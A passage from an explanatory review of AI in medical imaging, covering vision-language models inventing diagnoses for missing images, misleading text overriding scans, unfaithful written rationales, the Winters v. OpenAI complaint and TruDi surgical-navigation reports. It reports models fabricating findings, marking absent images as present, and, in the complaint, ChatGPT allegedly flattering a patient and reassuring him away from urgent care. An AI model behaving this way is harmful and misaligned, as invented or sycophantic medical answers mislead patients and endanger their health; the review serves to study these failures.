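Differences between the studies probably help explain why the rate is so far below the 60% in the Stanford study. Asadi and colleagues asked open questions and accepted free text. Vohra made the models fill in a form, where they had to state whether an image was present and could leave the diagnosis blank, which made declining easy. Vohra also tested newer models and counted only diagnoses, whereas the Stanford figure includes confident descriptions of birds and street scenes.

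Other features of the experiment should have raised the rate. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, which had increased mirages in the Stanford tests. Vohra counted responses that admitted the image was missing but still named a disease, which the Stanford judge would not have classified as mirages. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

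The patient description and the wording of the request strongly influenced the answers. Claude declined every request about a "skin mole" that gave no patient details. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" made it decline all 100 requests. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of its responses about chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients.

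Melanoma is more common in older white people and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have been reproducing real differences in risk. But those differences don't justify a diagnosis. Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma.

In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. A doctor who read the reasoning would see this warning, but it would be lost if hospital software copied only the diagnosis field into a patient's record. Checking the field about the image would not help either, because Claude had marked the image as present in all 100 responses.

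### How training allows mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right answers. The researchers compare the lowest loss possible for a model that ignores images with the lowest possible for one that uses them:

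extra loss from ignoring images = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty once the image is also known. If the question nearly determines the answer, both quantities are small, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer them.

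The same account could explain why the diagnoses lean towards serious disease. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so a model that fills in the most likely image for a question will often fill in an abnormal one.

Ahmed and colleagues retrained ten open models on questions paired with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image. The models had to decline to answer unless the image was correct. Across all the training runs, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. This mix-up is harder to notice than a blank image, which software can easily detect. The retraining also made models refuse some valid images. In four runs with one model, the share refused ranged from 3.5%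 to 25%.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that a model produces some mirages by answering from the text alone and others by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained simple classifiers to detect mirage-like answers from the internal activity of two open models. The best classifiers were over 95% accurate on radiology questions and less accurate on benchmarks where the text gives away more of the answers. If they are right about the two causes, removing clues from the text would prevent only the first kind.

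That evidence is indirect. The researchers labelled an answer as mirage-like when the model gave nearly the same response with and without the image, but a model that used the image and reached the obvious conclusion could also meet that criterion.

### When other information outweighs the image

In ordinary use, a model usually receives the image, often with a referral note or an old report, and that text can be wrong. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* that models interpreted images less accurately when the accompanying text conflicted with the image.

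Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, measured this effect for several kinds of information. They took 240 chest X-rays and asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose one of 12 labels for each. For every X-ray that a model labelled correctly on its own, they asked again with extra information. Some of it was accurate. The rest pointed to a plausible but wrong finding, for example through a rewritten note, another patient's X-ray or a misplaced arrow. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged across the models:

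| Added information | Accurate version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 28.1% | 60.9% |
| Reason for ordering the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| An earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| An arrow on the current X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% |

The column for accurate information shows how unstable the answers already were. A misleading reason for the X-ray changed 45.6% of correct answers, but an accurate one changed 31.3%, so the misleading content may account for only about 14 percentage points. The preliminary note had a much larger effect. When a misleading note made a model switch, the new answer matched the note's false finding 85% of the time. Misleading images mostly produced scattered errors, and only 17.6% of the switches they caused matched the intended wrong finding.

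These rates probably overstate how easily a good image reader would be misled. Accuracy on the X-rays alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and random guessing among 12 labels gives 8.3%. Some of the initially correct answers must therefore have been lucky guesses, which are easily changed. The models also had to reply with a single letter and could not decline to answer.

Instructions can reduce the effect. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image whenever it conflicted with the text, the share of correct answers lost to misleading notes fell from 77% to 41%. Telling the model only that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. The researchers did not test whether the first instruction also made the model disregard useful notes.

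A second image can also mislead a model. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, described earlier, adding a chest X-ray made current models more likely to falsely report a sign of disease in a photograph of a harmless lookalike. Claude Fable 5.1 described a patient's pupils as roughly equal from the photograph alone. When the researchers added an X-ray showing a tumour at the top of the lung, it reported a smaller right pupil, a known sign of such tumours. GPT-6 Astra recognised pale yellow nail polish from the photograph alone. When it also received an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which occur alongside such fluid in a rare syndrome.

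When the photograph showed a real sign of the same disease, the X-ray cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of significant errors from 15% to 2.5%. Doctors also use one finding to interpret another, so a model that ignored context would lose useful information. The increase in invented findings was statistically clear for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini 4 Argon. Another AI model judged the answers.

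### Do models in use ignore images?

There is strong evidence that benchmarks overstate models' visual skill, but this does not establish that models ignore images in use. Several teams removed the images from medical benchmarks and found that models kept much of their accuracy. On one benchmark, a text-only model scored highest. The size of the overstatement is less certain, because models can guess correctly and may have seen some of the questions in training. It also varies by benchmark. The RadLE cases, for example, came without a patient history, so their text contained few clues.

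Removing images can't establish the second claim, because a model that can guess many answers without them may still use them when they are provided. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

A better test changes the image and keeps the question the same. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions, choosing new images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as reliance on learned associations between images and answers. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images, because if it had ignored them and repeated its original answers, it could have scored no more than 17% on the new versions.

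Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on five open multimodal models in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked each model whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. An ideal model would change every correct answer when only one of the two X-rays showed the finding, and none when both or neither did.

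| Model | Correct answers changed when the truth reversed | Correct answers changed when the truth stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 54% | 22% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15% | 14% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question, so it ignored the image. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the correct answer did. The other three used the image, but when an answer they had got right became wrong, they still gave it about half the time. In a separate comparison on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems in the study scored 50% to 73%.

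The second claim is therefore true of some models and false of others. The swap test covered only open models, and no equally thorough test exists for the current leading commercial models. The lookalike photographs show that those commercial models use images, since adding an X-ray changed what they reported in the photograph. The data support the conclusion that they use images unreliably and let other information override what an image shows.

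A reviewer can't use confidence scores to tell which correct answers depend on the part of the image that shows the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that radiologists had marked as showing it. The models were no more confident in the correct answers that changed than in those that stayed the same.

### Why a written rationale is weak evidence

A reviewer might hope to learn from the model's explanation whether it used the scan. The explanation is informative only if a model that used the image would be more likely to write it than a model that did not. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

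odds after reading = odds before reading × P(rationale | model used image) ÷ P(rationale | model ignored image)

If a model that used the image and a model that did not would write the same rationale equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1. A reviewer who was 80% sure that the model had used the image should still be 80% sure after reading the rationale, however precise its description.

The available evidence suggests the ratio is often close to 1. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions that models wrote with and without images. Their text-only model also wrote explanations comparable to those of leading multimodal models, though it had never processed an X-ray.

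A correct diagnosis doesn't show that the model used the image. In an example from *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-5 mini examined a chest X-ray and correctly identified round shadows as electrodes on the patient's skin. Given a blank image instead, it chose the same answer and supported it with details about the electrodes' regular spacing and position on the skin. These details were plausible because they fit the diagnosis, which happened to be right.

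A rationale can still reveal an error if it mentions something the scan doesn't show. The reviewer has to look at the scan to notice this, ideally before reading the explanation, which may be persuasive. Later experiments address how such explanations affect doctors.

Software can check more directly by asking the model the same question with and without the image, or with another patient's image, and flagging answers that stay the same. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart scans built around such comparisons eliminated mirages without losing diagnostic accuracy. The check will also flag some sound answers, because a model that tends to answer "normal" when the chest X-ray is missing will give the same answer for a healthy patient whose X-ray it has read correctly. Someone will still have to look at the X-ray to tell whether a flagged answer is sound.

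## Patients who ask chatbots about scans and symptoms

When a patient shows a scan to a chatbot, usually no doctor sees the answer before the patient decides whether to go to hospital, wait for an appointment or do nothing. Few patients can read a CT scan well enough to know when to reject the answer.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit discussed below, says OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice. Elsewhere the complaint puts the number at "hundreds of millions" a day, which is hard to reconcile with the weekly figure. Neither figure measures how many people attach an image.

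Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, describe two situations in which patients ask chatbots about their scans. Some patients open their scans in a hospital app days before the follow-up appointment. Others photograph the screen straight after the scan, before a radiologist has finished the report. In both cases, the patient has an image but nobody to explain it. If the image fails to upload, the chatbot may give a diagnosis anyway.

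### Five models and one brain scan

Milan Toma and colleagues at the New York Institute of Technology gave five models the same brain CT scan. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, according to the university's account of the study, *Not All AI is Built to Diagnose* (Campo, 2026). Each had to name the type of scan, the location of the problem, the main diagnosis, the key features and other possible diagnoses.

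All five models recognised the scan as a brain CT. Four correctly diagnosed an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery) near the left middle cerebral artery. The fifth diagnosed a haemorrhage on the right side of the brain, getting both the kind of stroke and the side wrong. Treatment depends on the kind of stroke, because drugs that dissolve clots can make bleeding worse. The other four still disagreed about when the stroke had begun, which other regions it affected and which other diagnoses were possible.

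The researchers then had the models grade one another's answers. Some graded much more harshly than others. One mistook the new stroke on the scan for long-standing damage and marked the other answers down as a result. A patient who pastes one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion could therefore be told that a correct diagnosis is wrong.

Campo reports a 20% rate of fundamental error, which is one wrong answer out of five. The usual 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and even that assumes the five answers are a random sample of what chatbots say about scans. Toma's team deliberately chose an easy case, so the result does show that a leading model of late 2025 could fail on an obvious stroke. It doesn't show how often any of the five models would fail or which is best, since all five might be right on another scan.

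Which errors are most serious also depends on whether a patient or a hospital is using the model. A patient who reads "haemorrhage" will probably still seek emergency care, where doctors will look at the scan again, but one who reads that the damage is old has a reason to stay at home. GPT-5.4, a newer model, made this kind of reassuring mistake in *BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of AI on brain MRI, when it described cancer spreading in the bone as a haemorrhage that was clearing up. It also gave the same response to two different MRI images, though the response fitted only one of them. These examples were chosen to illustrate kinds of failure, so they don't provide an error rate either.

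*VLMs lag behind neuroradiologists* reports a larger test of five older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0, on 100 brain and spine cases. The models did much worse than the specialists, and the evaluators judged that a notable share of their answers could cause harm. A main reason was that the models missed conditions that needed fast treatment.

### Ten models on low back pain

Zhang and colleagues compared written advice with image reading. In November 2025 they gave ten models 25 questions that a patient with back pain might ask. The models included ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese systems. Experts divided the answers into 1,816 recommendations, checked each against clinical guidelines and found 88.4% accurate. The paid version of ChatGPT 5 reached 99% and gave no advice that could kill or permanently disable someone. ByteDance's Doubao scored lowest,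 at 77.8%, and may have done worse because all the questions were in English.

The same models then received five cases with images. In three, they had to write a radiology report from CT or MRI slices, and their diagnoses scored an average of 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. The other two cases came with a medical history and laboratory results, some of which conflicted with the images, and the models averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those averages are 23% and 59% of the way from the worst possible score to the best.

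Zhang and colleagues think the models did better on the last two cases because they diagnosed from the text. One patient had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the laboratory results included a positive test for HLA-B27, a gene variant common in people with the disease. Models usually got this main diagnosis right but missed or misdiagnosed secondary conditions that had to be identified from the images. This explanation fits the experiments in which a misleading note changed a model's reading of a chest X-ray. Running the two cases again without their images would have tested the explanation directly.

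Patients at home write the text that accompanies their images, and they may be wrong about what is the matter. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who describes a muscle strain and uploads an image of a fractured vertebra. A model that relies on the description could overlook the fracture. But a history often helps, so leaving the description out would not solve the problem. When von der Stück and colleagues added clinical information to radiology images, accuracy rose substantially, though some correct diagnoses became wrong.

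Five cases are too few to establish how well chatbots read images of the spine, and the researchers chose them to be difficult or misleading. AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* describes a larger test of five models on 171 X-rays and 200 MRI slices. Accuracy reached 94% for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, but the models struggled to identify stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. Most of these models were older than the ones in the back pain study, so the choice of cases probably explains much of the poor performance in that study.

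This unevenness is a problem in itself. Zhang and colleagues worry that a patient who gets good written advice from a chatbot will also trust its reading of a scan. They didn't study how patients react to the answers, so this is a guess, but it is a reasonable one because the wording of an answer about stenosis doesn't show that the model is worse at stenosis than at scoliosis.

### Winters v. OpenAI

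In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. The details that follow are allegations from his complaint.

Winters had a bowel disorder and chronic prostatitis, and felt doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, and he gradually asked it more about his health. In June 2025 he had two severe dizzy spells, the second while preaching. Emergency medical staff examined him after the second spell and thought his condition was stable.

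Back at home, he described his symptoms to ChatGPT. It diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It said he was right to rest in his recliner and was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he mentioned that people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before he collapsed, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous".

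On July 13, 2025, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived after intensive care. According to Tech Justice Law, his doctors concluded that the clots formed because he had moved so little, and one doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

The doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused some of the earlier symptoms. If clots caused the first dizzy spells, those clots had formed before Winters began resting in the recliner on the chatbot's advice. The harm would then have come mainly from the wrong diagnosis and the weeks of delay. The emergency staff who examined him in June would also have missed the clots.

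Four of the eight claims concern defective design and failure to warn, each pleaded both as strict liability (which requires no proof of carelessness) and as negligence. The fifth is that OpenAI was negligent because ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. The other three are for unfair business practices, for invasion of privacy, and a claim that Altman personally took charge of safety testing and rushed it. Besides damages, Winters wants the court to make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o, block requests for diagnosis and treatment, and suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe.

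OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The company faces similar suits, including one from the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who they say overdosed after ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In response to that suit, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said the version Nelson had used was no longer publicly available, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*. In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff treats the Winters case as an early warning to developers and health care companies because it comes alongside other suits and enforcement by US states.

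Images played only a small part in the Winters case. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results for guidance on his existing diagnoses, and the complaint doesn't allege that ChatGPT misread them. The alleged misdiagnosis rested on typed symptoms and blood pressure readings. During a dizzy spell, when he was lying on the floor and couldn't walk, he also sent one photograph showing the distance to his recliner and asked how to get back there. ChatGPT told him how to scoot across the floor. The alleged failure was that it answered his question without sending him for urgent care. A model that read images perfectly could make the same error, so the case is not an example of an injury caused by a chatbot's reading of a scan.

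### Disclaimers as a checkpoint

A chatbot that adds "please consult a doctor" leaves the patient to arrange the missing human review. This safeguard can protect patients only if the chatbot includes the advice, the patient follows it, and a doctor is available.

It often doesn't appear. Zhang and colleagues counted disclaimers in 82.8% of the answers to written questions and in 28% of the answers about images. In Toma's study, only one of the five models gave a suitable warning with its reading of the brain scan. The back pain figures varied widely between models:

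| Model | Written questions with a disclaimer | Image cases with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 25 of 25 | 3 of 5 |
| ChatGPT 5 Plus | 21 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25 of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 25 | 3 of 5 |
| Grok 4 | 21 of 25 | 0 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers teach models caution mostly with text, so a picture of a spine doesn't trigger the warning that the word "spine" would. That may be right, but the image cases, unlike the written questions, asked for a radiology report or a full diagnosis and treatment plan. Those requests sound like they come from a doctor, who wouldn't need a warning to seek medical advice. Gemini 3 Pro also gave warnings more often on images than on written questions, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

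Adding a disclaimer to every answer wouldn't solve the problem, because it wouldn't help patients tell good advice from bad. DeepSeek attached a disclaimer to every written answer and was accurate 79.7% of the time, while ChatGPT 5 Plus used fewer and was almost always accurate. Patients may well stop reading a warning if they see the same one under advice about stretching and advice about numb legs.

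The rest of an answer can also undercut its warning. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Winters in October 2024 to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, but such advice became rarer as his conversations grew longer. ChatGPT also sometimes weakened the advice it did give. For example, it mentioned that certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider", then added that he could most likely recover without medication. Throughout, the product carried a general label saying that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. This evidence concerns one man, and his lawyers chose the excerpts, so it does not establish how readers in general respond to disclaimers.

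A specific instruction, such as "go to an emergency department now", would be more useful because it separates urgent cases from the rest. But the model must first detect the emergency. The complaint cites a *Nature Medicine* study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for 960 responses. According to the complaint, the service missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. One remedy Winters seeks is for conversations to end automatically when someone needs immediate help. That would also require the model to detect the emergency, so it could fail in the same cases.

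According to the complaint, OpenAI's rules have prohibited people since October 2025 from using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. This makes the user responsible for involving a professional, and people who have no professional to involve are the most likely to break the rule.

### Compared with no advice at all

The best argument for medical chatbots is that some patients have few other places to get advice. Winters turned to the internet after "appointment after appointment" without an explanation he could accept. Others can't afford a doctor or face a long wait. Their alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or a guess, so written advice that is right 88% to 99% of the time could be a clear improvement. It would help more if it were easier to read. The back pain answers were written at an 11th to 12th grade level, while the recommended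 level for patients is grades 6 to 8.

Whether a chatbot gets more people with emergencies into hospital depends on what they would have done without it. If everyone follows its advice, the change is:

change in people who get care = N × (t − b)

Here N is the number of people with an emergency, t is the share the chatbot sends to hospital, and b is the share who would have gone anyway. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and the chatbot sends 50 of them to hospital. If 30 would have gone without it, 20 more people get care. If 70 would have gone, 20 fewer do, because the chatbot talks more people out of going than into going. The same chatbot can therefore help people who tend to avoid doctors and harm people who would have seen one. Winters, whose wife was a nurse and whose church urged him to go to hospital, may have been in the second group.

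This calculation leaves out false alarms, which cost money and fill waiting rooms. It also applies better to symptoms than to scans. Somebody who has a CT scan has usually seen a doctor already, and a radiologist's report is normally on its way. A chatbot's misreading harms the patient in the days before that report arrives, or afterwards if it reassured them enough to skip the appointment. No report follows when a patient asks about symptoms or a photograph taken at home, so a wrong answer goes uncorrected until they ask someone else.

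## AI medical devices: the TruDi surgical system and reports to the US regulator

Surgeons can judge medical advice far better than most patients can, but during an operation they may have only seconds to question it. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have sued over the system, blaming the AI software added to it in 2021. The companies deny this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

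### How TruDi works

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Surgeons reach them through the nose and can't always see the tip of an instrument directly. TruDi tracks the tip magnetically, according to clearance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Innolitics reproduces online. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgical team uses a probe to align a CT or MRI scan with the patient's face. The software then draws an icon of the tip on the scan and updates it ten times a second, while a tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement.

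The icon appears in the wrong place if the instrument's calibration is off, the scan doesn't line up with the head or the tracker slips. These faults can all occur without AI. According to the earlier documents on Innolitics, the version the FDA cleared in January 2020, before the AI software came out, tracked instruments in the same way.

The specification allows an error of 2 mm, expressed as a root mean square:

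RMS error = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n)

Each e is the distance between the displayed and true positions in one of n measurements. A system can meet this standard and still make an occasional large error. For example, if nine readings are 1 mm off and the tenth is 5.5 mm off, the result is just under 2 mm. In simulated operations, the 2020 version had an average error of 1.1 mm. The FDA cleared both that version and its 2023 successor without data from patients.

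In September 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two machine-learning functions (Acclarent, 2021). TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan taken before surgery, so that the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath draws the shortest route between two points that doesn't cross bone.

As Acclarent describes them, these functions don't calculate where the tip is. If they failed, they would mislabel a structure, omit a warning or plan a bad route. The 2021 software could still have made the system miscalculate the tip's position by interfering with older parts of the program, as any update can, but that would be an ordinary software bug rather than an AI error.

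### The Reuters count and two lawsuits

A February 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injured patient in the roughly three years before the change, and reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

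The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had operations in Texas in June 2022 and May 2023. In both, the surgeon used a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Each woman says that the operation damaged a carotid artery and that TruDi's AI contributed. Surgeons later removed part of Ralph's skull to give her brain room to swell.

Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool" and that the company set "only 80% accuracy" as its goal for some of the new technology. A court order prevented Reuters from reviewing the supporting material.

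The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent measured. If TruSeg mislabelled one structure in five, it would be a poor safety feature. But developers often score this kind of software by how much its outlines overlap with an expert's. An 80% overlap could mean a disagreement of a millimetre or two around the edge, which might not matter beside a large air space but could matter a great deal beside an artery.

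Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance does list another company, Biosense Webster (Israel), as the manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury. Both lawsuits were still under way in February 2026.

The same surgeon, Marc Dean, performed both operations. That is consistent with a fault in the device, a fault in how Dean used it, or chance. Ralph wanted to find out whether the cause was the surgeon's negligence, a mistake by the doctor monitoring her nerves, or a defective product, according to a state appeals court opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). Her lawyer said Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the monitoring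 seemed to have worked properly. The court blocked her attempt to question Acclarent under oath before she sued, because she hadn't shown why she needed to. It did not rule on whether TruDi was defective.

Dean's interests may also affect his account. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees up to 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi, which might incline him to defend the product. A surgeon whose patient is injured also has a reason to blame the equipment. Fernihough alleges that Dean warned Acclarent of unresolved problems before it added the AI, but Reuters couldn't establish whether he did.

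### Why more reports need not mean more risk

The reports come from MAUDE, a public FDA database. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. Several reports can therefore describe the same incident, and many incidents go unreported. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the data to calculate how often events occur, compare devices or track changes over time. That warning applies to comparing TruDi reports from before and after 2021.

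The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = procedures × problems per procedure × reports per problem

Only the second is a measure of risk, and MAUDE contains neither of the other two. The following figures are invented, but each of the last three rows produces the 100 reports that Reuters counted:

| | Procedures | Problems per 100 procedures | Total problems | Reports per 100 problems | Reports |
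|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5,000 | 4 | 200 | 4 | 8 |
| After AI, same risk | 25,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| After AI, higher risk | 10,000 | 25 | 2,500 | 4 | 100 |
| After AI, lower risk | 50,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Part of the rise is due to the second period being about a year longer than the first. Total reports rose about twelvefold, but reports per year rose about ninefold. A new product is also likely to be used in more operations as more hospitals buy it, and publicity about a fault can make people more likely to report the next one.

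The rise in reported injuries is harder to attribute to changes in reporting habits, because doctors probably report a stroke more consistently than a frozen screen. If those habits stayed the same, the number of operations would have had to rise about tenfold for the risk of injury per operation to remain constant. Such a rise is possible for a recently launched device, but only sales or usage records, which the companies hold, could confirm it.

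Even proof that the risk had risen wouldn't show that AI was the cause. MAUDE has no separate field for the software version or for whether the surgeon was using an AI function. The FDA planned to move the database into a new system during 2026, according to its *MDR Data Files*, but the move can't recover details missing from existing reports.

Imprecise navigation was also a known problem before AI. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) examined MAUDE reports on sinus navigation systems from all manufacturers between 2018 and 2022. It found 1,857 events in 1,565 reports, including 427 cases of imprecision and 14 leaks of spinal fluid. When Acclarent launched TruDi's AI functions in 2021, it called TruDi the first and only such system with AI, so most of those events presumably involved systems without AI.

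### What the TruDi recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report, because the company has investigated the product and acknowledged a problem. At least four recalls have involved TruDi parts. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers one, and copies of FDA data on the website RegDataLab cover three others: *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) and *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024).

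| Start of recall | Product | Units | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Calibration problem that made the display show the wrong tip orientation |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Incorrect calibration, so accuracy might not meet the specification |
| September 2023 | Navigation software used with certain curettes (scraping tools) | 141 | Software design change; displayed tip location differed from the true one |
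| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Incorrect calibration that could make the display show the wrong tip location |

Three of the four recalls were for calibration faults, and the first came more than two years before the AI functions. The largest began six weeks after Acclarent announced those functions, but lot numbers suggest that many of the recalled instruments were older. Calibration faults could explain some of the later reports of wrong locations without any contribution from AI.

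The 2023 recall gives the plaintiffs more support because the FDA lists a software design change as the cause, which shows that changing TruDi's software could make the display wrong. However, the recall record doesn't mention AI, and the fault affected curettes, whereas Ralph and Fernihough had balloon operations.

### Other AI devices

Reuters also searched for reports on other products and found at least 1,401, filed between 2021 and October 2025, on devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 products that use AI. At least 115 of the reports, or about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total overstates the role of AI, because it would include a broken cable on a scanner with an AI function. The count of 115 could be too high, because some software problems have nothing to do with AI, or too low, because someone who reports that a device showed the wrong location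 may not know whether software was responsible.

A report by itself can establish little, as two disputes show. In June 2025 somebody reported that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report didn't mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA hadn't asked it to do anything. Neither side has published the images, which would show whether the labels were wrong.

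In at least 16 other reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which analyse the heart's electrical rhythm rather than images, allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentions an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or problems displaying data, but declined to explain every case fully. A display problem would not be an error by the algorithm, but it could still keep a doctor from seeing a warning.

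Medtronic says its AI greatly reduces false alerts while keeping the true ones, but also warns that the AI can misclassify real events. Fewer false alerts save doctors a lot of work. But when the AI wrongly removes a true alert, nothing prompts anyone to look at the recording, so the error may never be reported to MAUDE. Databases of reported events are therefore likely to undercount missed findings in particular.

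The best evidence of a wider problem is an August 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, reported by Reuters. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. As with TruDi, a recall doesn't necessarily mean the device's AI was at fault. But the early timing suggests that testing before authorisation misses faults that soon appear in use.

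Most AI devices can reach the US market without tests on patients. The manufacturer shows that the product is equivalent to one already on sale, which may contain no AI. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that this approach isn't "up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. The FDA's main unit for assessing AI in medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025, according to current and former employees. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

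### How much a surgeon can check

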